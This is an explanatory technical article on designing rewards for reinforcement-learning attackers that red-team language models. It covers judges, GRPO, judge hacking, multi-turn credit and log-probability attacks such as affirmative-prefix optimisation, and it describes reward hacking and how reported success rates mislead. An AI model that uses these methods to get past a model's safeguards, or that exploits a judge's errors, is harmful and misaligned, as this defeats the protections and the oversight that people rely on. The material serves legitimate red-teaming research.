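# Reward design for red-teaming language models with reinforcement learning

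## What is a red-teaming reward supposed to measure?

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find the inputs that make it misbehave before other people find them. Human testers do this by hand, but the expense limits how many inputs they can try. Automated red-teaming uses a second language model to write the attacks, and reinforcement learning is one way to train it. Each prompt the model writes gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward prompts more likely. The approach goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used one copy of DeepMind's Gopher model to provoke offensive replies from another copy acting as a chatbot. Training makes the attacking model better at whatever the reward measures, even if that differs slightly from what the testers care about.

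The attacker is the model being trained, and the target is the model being tested, whose weights stay fixed. A judge, which may be a classifier or another language model, reads the target's reply (the completion) and scores whether it shows the behaviour the testers are looking for. Terms vary between papers. For example, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) calls the attacker an investigator.

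In a harmless example, an operator has put a code word, HERON, into the target model's hidden instructions, with an order never to reveal it. The target behaviour is a leak, in which the model reveals the word to a user who does not already know it.

### One training step

*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of training, describes each attempt as a chain of a starting prompt, the attacker's prompt, the target's reply and the judge's report. In the code-word case, the starting prompt states the goal, and the attacker samples, say, eight different prompts for it. The target answers each in a fresh conversation, and the judge scores each reply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts like the successful ones more probable, and the next step starts from the updated attacker.

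Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, write the objective of such training as an expected reward minus a penalty. With $g$ for the goal, $x$ for the attacker's prompt, $y$ for the completion and $\pi_\theta$ for the attacker, it reads

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(g,x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(x\mid g)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid g)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the attacker has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. It is the average, over the attacker's prompts, of the log of the ratio between the attacker's probability for a prompt and the reference model's. The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight in the reward. Without it, the attacker's prompts can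 stop resembling ordinary language or collapse into a single prompt. Zheng and colleagues found the penalty essential in their ablations.

The reward arrives as a bare number, with no derivative to follow back through the judge and the target. Policy-gradient methods do without one. They sample prompts, look at what each earned, and raise or lower the probability of every token in a prompt according to whether that prompt did better or worse than expected. The difference from expectation is the advantage. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains an additional network to supply the expectation. GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, takes it from the other attempts at the same goal:

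$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If one of the eight code-word prompts produces a leak, the mean reward is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.35, so the successful prompt has an advantage of about 2.5 and each failure about −0.35. If four of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of only about 0.9. Because each advantage depends on the other prompts' rewards, practitioners often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

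GRPO gives a rare successful attack a large advantage, but it cannot produce the first success. When all eight prompts in a group fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty affects the update. Guo and colleagues chose GRPO partly because successful attacks are rare, but their claim that comparison within a group deals with this seems too strong. They themselves train against deliberately weakened copies of the target.

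Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that the division can make gradients unstable on very easy and very hard prompts, and describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out. The division may have only a modest effect on which prompts training focuses on. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that in a simulated run with groups of eight, 17.0% of GRPO's gradient came from prompts with solve rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. Still, most red-teaming goals are hard, and on hard prompts a single lucky pass, which may be the judge's mistake, gets the most weight.

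### Writing the goal down

The trainer can state the code-word goal as an exact string, so that only the completion "The code word is HERON." counts as success. The goal can also be a rubric, a written criterion for a judge to apply, such as "the completion tells the user the code word, or enough to work it out". Or it can be a deterministic check, a short program that searches the completion for "HERON".

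The exact string match, the letter search and the rubric pick out different completions. The exact match misses a target that answers "It's heron". The letter search catches that answer but misses a target that spells the word backwards or describes a grey wading bird, and it wrongly passes an innocent reply about wetlands that mentions herons. It also passes a reply that repeats the word from the attacker's own prompt, so the trainer has to keep the word from the attacker or change it between attempts. The rubric covers all these cases in principle, but a judge has to interpret it.

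Deterministic checks are less reliable than they look, because a reply can match the pattern without causing the harm. Perez and colleagues used pattern-matching to search 100,000 chatbot replies for US Social Security numbers, and it flagged 1,006 replies. These contained 825 distinct numbers, of which only 32 occurred in the model's training data. Of those 32, 31 were apparently fake and one was potentially real. All the matches had the right format, but the harm at issue was the disclosure of a real person's number.

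The rewards a trainer can use also depend on access to the target. With black-box access, a trainer can only send prompts and read completions; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this typical of most current third-party evaluations. With probability access, the trainer can also read how likely the target is to produce a given text after any prompt, such as "The code word is HERON", even if the target never writes that sentence in a thousand samples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places this in a middle, "grey-box" tier, and notes that log-probabilities can also let an outsider reconstruct details of a model's architecture, which gives companies a reason to withhold them. Weight access, the paper's white-box tier, also exposes internal activations and gradients.

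A black-box reward uses only sampled completions, while a logit-based reward uses the target model's probabilities. The training loop can use either reward, and Perez and colleagues designed theirs to need only black-box access.

### From the true rate to the reward

Each prompt has three quantities associated with it: the true rate, which is the probability that the target leaks when given that prompt; the judge's estimate of that rate; and the reward the optimiser receives. Papers tend to report the judge's estimate as the attack success rate (ASR), but a developer wants to know the true rate.

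Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 prompts, the target answers each once, and the judge passes 30 of the completions. A careful reader finds that 20 of the 30 are real leaks and that the judge missed none among the rest. The reported ASR, as a share of prompts, is 3%, but the true ASR is 2%. The judge's precision, the share of its declared successes that are real, is 67%. The judge wrongly passed only 10 of 980 harmless completions, about 1%, but leaks are so rare that these errors make up a third of its declared successes. Against a better-defended target that leaks twice in 1,000 prompts, the same 1% error rate still produces about ten false passes, and precision falls to roughly 17%.

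All this assumes that somebody has defined a real leak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) separates the success criterion from the judge that applies it, and points out that studies of attacks on language models seldom spell the criterion out. The judge's accuracy can't be measured until somebody has decided whether, for example, a hint about wading birds counts as a leak. The paper also warns that a judge's error rates can differ between attack methods. An attack that makes the target give garbled replies may collect more false passes, so two attackers with a reported ASR of 3% may not be equally good.

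The reward the optimiser receives is even further from what the designer wants to measure. If a prompt succeeds 5% of the time and is scored on a single completion, it gets a 1 or, far more often, a 0. Designers also reshape the score. Perez and colleagues used $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that a reply is offensive. The reward is 2.3 at $r=0.9$ and 4.6 at $r=0.99$, so the attacker doubles its reward by making the classifier surer about a reply it already rates as very probably offensive. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group, so a real leak has an advantage of zero if all eight prompts in the group leak.

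### Reward hacking and judge hacking

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, two different reward functions have this property only if one of them is constant, so hardly any proxy qualifies. The theorem only establishes what is possible, so how much a particular attacker will exploit its proxy in a few hundred training steps has to be measured.

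*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several distinct mechanisms as reward hacking, including exploiting a learned reward and tampering with the test environment, and advises against pooling them into one rate.

Judge hacking is a rise in reward that comes from the judge's errors rather than from the target showing the behaviour. It counts whether or not anyone meant the attacker to exploit those errors, and it can happen while the true rate is also rising. Suppose the 1,000 code-word prompts came from the reference model, and each either always passes the judge or never does. With a reward of 1 or 0, the ideal attacker under the objective above produces each prompt with probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$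 that factor is about 7.4 for a passing prompt. The judge would now pass 186 prompts in 1,000, of which 124 are real leaks and 62 are false. True ASR has risen sixfold, so this is not reward hacking by the *Correlated Proxies* definition, but 52 of the 156 additional passes, a third of the rise, come from the judge's mistakes.

Real attackers seldom produce such an even mixture. Zheng and colleagues describe them as finding a few high-reward patterns and repeating them. If an attacker settles on a pattern that is a false pass, none of its gain is real.

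In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which flaw gets exploited first, though in mathematics rather than red-teaming. They used GRPO to train a small model whose answers were marked by an LLM judge. They counted a flaw as exploited only when accepted wrong answers of that type rose at least five percentage points above their level at step 0. By that definition, the code-word judge's ten original false passes are error, and only the increase is hacking. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first flaw exploited had the highest product of how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in six of the runs. Exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group and so gets the unusually large advantage described above.

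Lyu and colleagues had to introduce the flaws by fine-tuning, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. A red-teaming attacker also has to get the flaw into another model's completion. The rule may therefore apply only roughly to red-teaming, but it still means that auditing the judge alone doesn't show whether the attacker can get the other model to produce the flaw.

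### The first results, from 2022

Perez and colleagues built their judge by fine-tuning a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model on a dataset of adversarial conversations with chatbots. The attacker and the target were both 280-billion-parameter models. The attacker had to write questions that could open a conversation, and any output without a question mark received a fixed reward of −3. The team first sampled half a million questions from the untrained attacker and fine-tuned it on those that had drawn offensive replies. They then trained it with an actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm, testing three KL penalty strengths.

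| Source of questions | Replies classed as offensive | Self-BLEU (higher means more alike) | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| RL, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| RL, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| RL, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

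At the weakest KL penalty, 78% of the questions contained the same word because the attacker kept generating one kind of hypothetical question that worked. Only the KL penalty in the objective discourages this, since a leak or an insult earns the same reward the thousandth time as the first. Later work found the same tradeoff between attack success and variety. *No Offense Taken* (2023) used PPO and a much smaller attacker. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies to the better of its two fine-tuned attackers from 42% to 69%, but also raised that attacker's Self-BLEU, a measure of repetition, from 51 to 59. The rate for the weaker attacker rose only from 3.7% to 4.2%. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the repetition to overfitting to the reward, and several groups have since added rewards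 for variety.

The offensive-reply figures in the table are estimates from the same classifier that gave the reward. That classifier was right 84.5% of the time on its own test data. Its 15.5% error rate is about four times the 3.7% that the untrained attacker scored, but the test conversations were adversarial, so one rate can't simply be subtracted from the other. We can't tell from these figures how much of the climb from 3.7% to 42.3% was judge hacking. Perez and colleagues acknowledged the risk and advised testers to use a classifier with many false positives only to find candidates for other classifiers or human annotators to confirm.

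## How does a judge turn a completion into a reward?

Perez and colleagues were looking for one kind of harm, so a single classifier could score every reply. Later trainers have wanted attackers that can pursue many different goals, including some that no existing classifier can detect. These trainers mostly use one of four judges: a classifier trained to detect harm, a language model with the same instruction for every goal, a language model with a separate rubric for each goal, or the target itself. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a training loop in which the scorer runs as a separate service, so testers can replace one judge with another, or with a short program, without changing the rest of the loop. A program is enough for testing over-refusal, for example, because the attacker looks for harmless requests that the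 target refuses, and the reward only has to record whether it refused.

### Four kinds of judge

A harm classifier is usually the judge that needs the least compute. It reads the completion, sometimes with the conversation before it, and returns a probability that the text is harmful. Zheng and colleagues used small hate-speech detectors, and a run of 50,000 queries with GPT-2-sized models as attacker and target took between 30 minutes and an hour on one consumer graphics card.

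*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) used a larger classifier, Llama Guard, a language model that labels messages "safe" or "unsafe". The reward is based on the probability that Llama Guard assigns to "unsafe", which gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a two-way label. This probability comes from the judge, so the reward still requires only black-box access to the target.

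Neither kind of classifier would flag a leaked code word, because "The code word is HERON" is a polite sentence. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for data exfiltration and insecure code. Content-safety datasets contain few or no examples of either, so classifiers trained on them will probably miss both.

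A general-purpose language model can judge such goals if its prompt states what the attacker was trying to achieve. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to read the goal and the completion and return several subscores, with the same scoring instructions for every goal. This works for any goal that fits in a sentence, but every attempt needs a call to a large commercial model. The judge also doesn't see the attacker's prompt when it scores the completion, so in the code-word case it couldn't tell a leak from a reply that repeats a word the attacker had supplied. Showing the judge the prompt would fix that, but would also let the attacker's wording influence the judge.

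The third option is to write separate criteria for each goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* had already automated this step. Padmakumar and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to write five yes/no questions per goal. A "yes" means the target did what the attacker wanted. For the code word, one question might be whether the reply contains HERON, and another whether the reply describes the word closely enough to identify it.

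The paper doesn't explain how the judge combines its five answers into one verdict, and the method affects how often the judge is wrong. Suppose each question wrongly gets a "yes" on 2% of harmless replies, independently of the others. If any "yes" counts as success, the judge wrongly passes almost 10% of harmless replies. If all five answers must be "yes", it passes almost none, but it also rejects a real leak whenever one question doesn't fit it.

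The last option is to have the target mark its own replies against the rubric. This avoids hosting a second model, but the judge then shares the target's blind spots. A model that recommends a non-existent software package because it misclassifies the package as real may well repeat the mistake when marking the recommendation.

| Judge | What it reads | What it returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
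| Harm classifier | Completion, sometimes the whole conversation | Probability of harm | Cheap to run, but misses behaviours outside its training data |
| Language model, general instruction | Goal and completion | One grade or several subscores | A large-model call for each attempt |
| Language model, rubric per goal | Rubric and completion | Yes/no answers, reduced to a verdict | A model call for each attempt, plus writing and checking rubrics |
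| Target as judge | Rubric and its own completion | Yes/no answers, reduced to a verdict | More queries to the target, and shared blind spots |

Running a language-model judge can take as much hardware as training the attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues used two machines with eight H100 processors each, one to train the attacker and the other to run the judge. One pass through their 36,220 training prompts, with five attacks per prompt, required scoring about 181,000 attacks and took roughly 15 hours.

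### What comparisons of judges have found

Padmakumar and colleagues wanted an attacker that could accept any goal described in plain language, even one that had no evaluator during training. They took their goals from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner for language models. They trained on 15 goals, mostly about offensive content, and held out six others, including getting the target to write code that imports non-existent packages. The attacker was a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B.

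Before training, three large models each wrote rubrics and applied them to old garak data. Their verdicts matched those of garak's own detectors about equally often, so Qwen3-235B was chosen for its licence. During training, the judge was either Qwen3-8B or the target model itself.

They found the target "generally more effective" as judge than Qwen3-8B, but they give no figures for this comparison, and each result comes from a single run because compute was limited. The judge's size may also explain the difference. The targets were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B. When Qwen3-8B is the target, both options are the same model, so the comparison depends on the other two targets. Both are larger than Qwen3-8B, and a larger model may be a better judge whether or not it's also the target. "Effective" also seems to refer to the success rate of the resulting attacker rather than the judge's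 accuracy.

The best attacker was trained with Gemma as both target and judge. Its average ASR on the training goals was 85%, compared with 33.9% for Qwen3-8B before training. On the held-out goals, the trained attacker averaged 29.4% and the untrained model 20.9%. The gain may be much smaller because the skill transfers poorly to new goals, but the scoring also differed. Qwen3-235B scored the training goals with the same generated rubrics that had supplied the reward, while garak's detectors, which are mostly pattern-matching programs, scored the held-out ones. These detectors produce both false positives and false negatives. The malware detector, for example, missed code in languages such as PowerShell because it had no patterns for them. On some held-out goals, both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero because the goal descriptions no longer matched what the detectors test for.

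Belaire and colleagues compared four classifiers as the source of reward. They measured success as the share of goals for which the target gave at least one harmful reply within five turns. The success rate was 75.2% after training with the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 75.1% with the one-billion version, 69.4% with the older Llama Guard 2 and 62.2% with ShieldGemma, Google's two-billion-parameter classifier. They conclude that stronger guards produce stronger attackers. The near-tie between the two versions of Llama Guard 3 suggests that a much smaller judge can sometimes work about as well. However, the same ranking could appear if the evaluation judge resembled Llama Guard 3, because attackers trained with Llama Guard 3 would already have learned to satisfy a similar judge.

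Results like these are hard to compare across papers because both the training code and the judge differ. RedRFT, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, addresses this by using the same sequence of prompt, reply and judge's report for every method. The report can hold several numbers, such as a toxicity score and a separate penalty for gibberish. If the judge is a language model that explains its reasoning, another step must extract a number from the text.

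The benchmark then runs five published methods on the same PPO code, with three random seeds each. The methods differ only in their bonuses for novelty and in how they handle gibberish. Some subtract a fixed multiple of the gibberish score from the reward. Others set a limit of 0.1 on the average gibberish score and adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the average is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. Zheng and colleagues found that the methods with a limit balanced toxicity and prompt readability better.

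They also replace the single success rate with a curve showing the share of prompts that score above each toxicity threshold, leaving out gibberish. The curve shows whether one method's lead depends on the threshold. But the toxicity scores were recorded during training and come from the same classifier that gave the reward, so a method that was better at fooling that classifier would also rank higher.

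Zheng and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that their framework is insensitive to the choice of judge. They used one hate-speech detector for a task where models continue film reviews and another for a task where models follow instructions, but they never swapped detectors within a task. They describe language-model judges without testing any, and their target replies were only 30 tokens long.

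### Binary and graded scores

A binary judge returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Padmakumar and colleagues added a third level. Their reward is −0.2 if no attack can be extracted from the attacker's badly formatted output, 0 if the attack is well formatted but fails, and 1 if it succeeds. The extra level teaches the attacker to follow the format, but the attacker still learns nothing from a group of well-formatted attacks that all fail.

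They also tried rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, and report better validation results with −0.2, 0 and 1. There is little reason to expect a difference under GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, therefore has no effect. The two schemes differ only in where a well-formatted failure falls between unusable output and success, which is a fifth of the way up in the first and a sixth in the second. With single runs, the reported improvement could easily be chance.

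A graded judge can distinguish between attempts that a binary judge would score the same. Suppose all eight prompts fail to extract the code word, but one draws the reply "I do have a code word, but I can't share it." A binary judge scores all eight 0, which gives the attacker nothing to learn from. A graded judge might score that reply 0.3 and the others 0, giving its prompt a positive advantage and the other seven negative ones. This helps the attacker if prompts that draw an admission are also closer to drawing the word itself.

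The admission's advantage is about 2.5, the same as a lone full leak would have received, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. A score of 0.05 would have had almost exactly the same effect as 0.3. While no prompt in the group produces a full leak, the attacker may learn to elicit admissions instead, and trainers can't prevent this just by keeping partial credit small. Once another prompt in the group produces a leak and scores 1, the leak has an advantage of about 2.4 and the admission only about 0.4.

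### A multiplicative rubric

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to limit this problem through the way they combine subscores. GPT-4.1 rates each completion from 0 to 10 on intent alignment ($a$), meaning how far the reply addresses the goal, on harmful content ($c$) and on detail ($d$). The reward is

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

Dividing by 200 puts the result between 0 and 1. Because $a$ multiplies everything else, a reply that ignores the goal gets a reward of 0, however harmful or detailed it is. A plain average, $(a+c+d)/30$, can still reward such a reply. The table applies both formulas to four possible replies in the code-word case. The subscores are invented, and the leak itself counts as the harm.

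| Reply | $a$ | $c$ | $d$ | Multiplicative reward | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer about train timetables | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Vague hint that the code word is an animal | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.40 |
| States the word and explains its purpose | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long explanation of how code words work, no leak | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The multiplication corrects the reward for the train timetables, which would earn 0.30 under the average. It also widens the gap between the vague hint and the full leak. The problem is the last row, where a thorough lecture that gives nothing away earns half the maximum reward, almost three times as much as a hint that reveals something. A strict judge might lower $a$ for such a reply, but the formula doesn't require the reply to be harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the condition as on-topic and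 either harmful or detailed, so they meant it to work this way. Multiplying all three subscores and dividing by 1,000 would reduce the lecture's reward to zero, but it would also cut the hint's reward to 0.042.

In multi-turn conversations, the team ended an attack early once its reward passed 0.9. With whole-number subscores, passing 0.9 requires $a=10$ and at least 19 of the 20 points for harm and detail, so the lecture couldn't end a conversation as a success, though it could still affect what the attacker learned.

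Multiplication also brings back some of the sparsity that grading was supposed to remove. Eight refusals of different lengths would get different averages, but with $a=0$ they all get zero. To keep training going, Bullwinkel and colleagues added a score for the attacker's own prompt, with half the weight of the completion score. It is built in the same way, by multiplying faithfulness to the goal by the sum of coherence and adherence to the assigned strategy, then dividing by 200.

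The reward combines the completion score and the prompt score using GDPO, which standardises each score separately within the group, takes their weighted sum, and then standardises the result over the whole batch. If the raw scores were added instead, prompt scores ranging from 0 to 1 would almost entirely determine the reward in a group whose completion scores ranged only from 0 to 0.1. Standardising them separately preserves the influence of these small differences between completions. When all the completion scores in a group are identical, however, the prompt score alone determines which prompts become more likely. The attacker then learns to write prompts that GPT-4.1 scores highly, regardless of how the target responds.

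In longer conversations, the attacker would start answering the harmful goal itself instead of getting the target to do so. This happened often enough that the team added a rule for it. They set the prompt score to zero whenever the attacker's message contained code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which were usually signs of this failure.

The final evaluation used a different judge, the classifier supplied with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. By that measure, the single-turn attacker built on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1, up from 33.0% before training. Unless the HarmBench classifier also favors detailed lectures, most of what the attacker learned can't have been specific to the training judge's tendency to reward them.

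### Credit across turns and within a prompt

When an attack takes several messages, the trainer also has to decide which message deserves the reward. Suppose an attacker chats about birds, then about secrets, and gets the code word on its third message, so the judge scores the three replies 0, 0 and 1. The trainer can reward each message for the reply it gets (0, 0 and 1), give all three messages the final score of 1, or pass later rewards back with a discount. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the messages earn 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

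Bullwinkel and colleagues reward each of the attacker's messages for the reply it gets. For each goal, they ran four conversations of up to three turns and compared all the messages (up to 12) as one group. The reward therefore shows which message worked. But an opening message that makes a later success possible earns close to zero if the target refuses it, and will often fall below the group's average. The prompt score partly makes up for this in longer conversations, because GPT-4.1 reads the attacker's messages as a series and rates how well they build on each other. Adapting over several turns raised the trained Qwen2.5-14B attacker's success rate on HarmBench from 79.5% to 91.0%, although the untrained model's rate also rose, from 33.0% to 60.0%.

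Belaire and colleagues chose discounting and split the attacker into two levels. A high-level policy reads the conversation and the goal, then writes a short guide for the next turn, such as a persona to adopt. A low-level policy, which never sees the goal, turns the guide into a message one token at a time. Each level has a critic that estimates future reward, so the high-level critic can assign a high value to an opening that earns no immediate reward but tends to lead to reward later.

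The reward for a turn is the harm score of the target's reply minus the harm score of the attacker's message. If Llama Guard gives the reply 0.8 and the message 0.3, the turn earns 0.5. A blunt request that scores 0.9 and gets a reply scoring 0.95 earns only 0.05. In an experiment without the subtraction, the attacks didn't become stealthier on their own.

Training the low-level policy also requires estimating which words in a message mattered. Its total reward is the same difference plus a term for how closely the message matches the guide. The method masks a token, recomputes the total, and credits the token with the drop. It also masks pairs, because two words can work together so that removing either one alone changes little. A 40-token message has 780 pairs, so the method considers only the tokens that receive the most attention from Llama Guard. With ten such tokens, there are 10 single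 masks and 45 pairs. Each of these 55 versions needs two more harm scores, which adds 110 per message.

The formula masks words in the prompt but keeps the target's reply fixed, so it measures how much each word changes Llama Guard's scores for the existing exchange. It doesn't measure whether the target would have replied differently without that word, which would require querying the target again for every mask. A word that helped elicit the reply may therefore get little credit if masking it barely changes Llama Guard's scores. Still, in the team's ablation, this scheme did better than spreading the reward evenly over the tokens or letting it decay along the message, and masking pairs of tokens as well as single tokens did better than masking single tokens alone.

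Both levels contributed to the result. The full system succeeded on 75.2% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B within five turns. Training the low level while keeping the high level fixed gave 47.0%, and training the high level while keeping the low level fixed gave 40.7%. A low-level policy without any hierarchy reached 31.2%, and the untrained system reached 2.1%. In these tests, the target received only the latest message. When it received the whole conversation, as a deployed chatbot normally would, the full system's success rate fell to 62.5%.

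When one harmful reply is enough to achieve a goal, each additional reply gives the judge another chance to record a false success. If the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful, independently each time, it will find a false success in about 5% of harmless five-turn conversations and 26% of thirty-turn ones. In thirty-turn tests by Belaire and colleagues, the full system succeeded on 55.0% of goals against GPT-4o, while HARM, an older multi-turn method, succeeded on 6.3%. Even if all of HARM's successes were false, the judge's error rate would be only about 0.2% per reply, which is far too low to explain the 55.0% unless the judge makes many more mistakes on the new attacker's conversations.

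## What does a reward based on the target's probabilities measure?

A trainer who can read the target's probabilities can write out a leak in advance and measure how likely the target was to produce it. This measurement can serve as a reward before the target has leaked anything, when a judge that passes only real leaks would have nothing to reward.

### The log-probability of a fixed string

Let $y$ be the fixed string and $x$ the attacker's prompt. The target writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

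$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

To compute this, the trainer runs the target once on the prompt followed by the string and reads off the probability of each token in the string given everything before it. The target doesn't have to generate any text.

Suppose "The code word is HERON" is five tokens long, and the attacker has written two prompts that differ only in how likely they make the first token.

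| Token | Probability, first prompt | Log | Probability, second prompt | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| code | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| word | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| HERON | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Whole string | 0.00081 | −7.12 | 0.0081 | −4.82 |

The second prompt is ten times as likely to produce the string, and the reward reflects this even if no reply leaks it. Sampling would probably miss the difference, because with eight replies to each prompt, the chance of seeing the string at least once is 0.6% for the first and 6.3% for the second. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes more generally that an average over $n$ samples is nearly always zero when the true probability is far below $1/n$, so the average can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

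If the string really is a leak and the target samples from these same probabilities, the string's probability is also a lower bound on the true leak rate. This reward doesn't use a judge, so it has no judge errors. As with the letter search, though, the trainer has to stop the attacker from supplying the word itself, because a prompt that tells the target to repeat the sentence would earn almost the maximum reward.

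The trainer could also use the probability itself instead of its logarithm. This equals the average reward from an exact-match check, without the sampling noise. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared probability and log-probability rewards for training models to answer questions rather than to attack. Both worked on short answers, but only log-probabilities worked on long ones, where the probabilities were so close to zero that the model learned nothing from them.

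The logarithm does change which attacker scores best. If half of an attacker's prompts have a leak probability of 0.5 and the other half have $10^{-10}$, it gets a leak 25% of the time, but its average log-probability is −11.9. An attacker whose prompts all have a leak probability of 0.001 averages −6.9, so it scores higher under the log-probability reward, even though a red-teamer would much rather have the first attacker.

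### Rewarding the start of an answer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) popularized a version of this objective. The paper identifies two problems with using a complete harmful answer as the string. Many other answers would also count as success, some of them more likely than the chosen one, and a string written for one request can't be used to find an attack that works on many requests.

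The reward used only the target's probability of producing the opening of a compliant answer, in which it agrees and restates the request. In the code-word case, this opening might be "Certainly, the code word is". The expectation was that a target that had started to comply would carry on. Using only the first token would have been too weak, because a prompt could change the subject and get the target to agree to something else, such as telling a joke. Restating the request ties the agreement to the goal.

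Their method searched for individual prompts using gradients from the target's weights rather than reinforcement learning, but it optimised the same log-probability. It made Llama-2-7B-Chat output 57% of a set of harmful strings exactly. A single attack text optimised on 25 harmful requests also worked on 84% of 100 new ones. When they optimised against four models and tested on others, success on the others rose at first and then began to fall, even though the loss was still decreasing slightly.

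A likely opening is not the same as a likely leak. If $o$ is the opening, the chance of getting the behaviour by that route is

$$p(o\mid x)\;\times\;P(\text{behaviour}\mid x,\,o),$$

and the reward depends only on the first factor. Under the first prompt in the table, the opening "The code word is" has a probability of 0.00162, and HERON follows half the time. Suppose the attacker finds a prompt that raises the opening to 0.9, but the target nearly always continues with "confidential", so that HERON follows with probability 0.0009. The reward has climbed from −6.43 to −0.11, and the leak rate is still 0.00081.

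Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, found something similar in practice. They ran attacks with the affirmative-opening objective against four open-weight models and labelled 800 replies by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but the kind of failure varied between models. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 seldom refused, and instead gave replies that were incomplete or didn't do what the request asked, such as sarcastic ones. Prompts with a lower loss got fewer refusals, but the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

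The team then put the opening directly into the target's reply, which is equivalent to driving the loss to zero. Direct refusals disappeared, yet most replies still failed. I think this is the most convincing evidence in the paper, because it shows that even a perfect optimiser would have had the same problem, so weak optimisation can't be the explanation.

Evaluations can make the same mistake. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the method of Zou and colleagues on a small Qwen model and measured a success rate of 93.3% by checking the replies for stock refusal phrases. The rate was 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the content of the replies.

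### Choosing a better opening

Ideally, the objective would add up the probabilities of every reply that shows the behaviour:

$$\log\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}} p(y\mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all such replies. That set is far too large to list. Zhu and colleagues kept the cheap calculation on openings but chose the openings more carefully.

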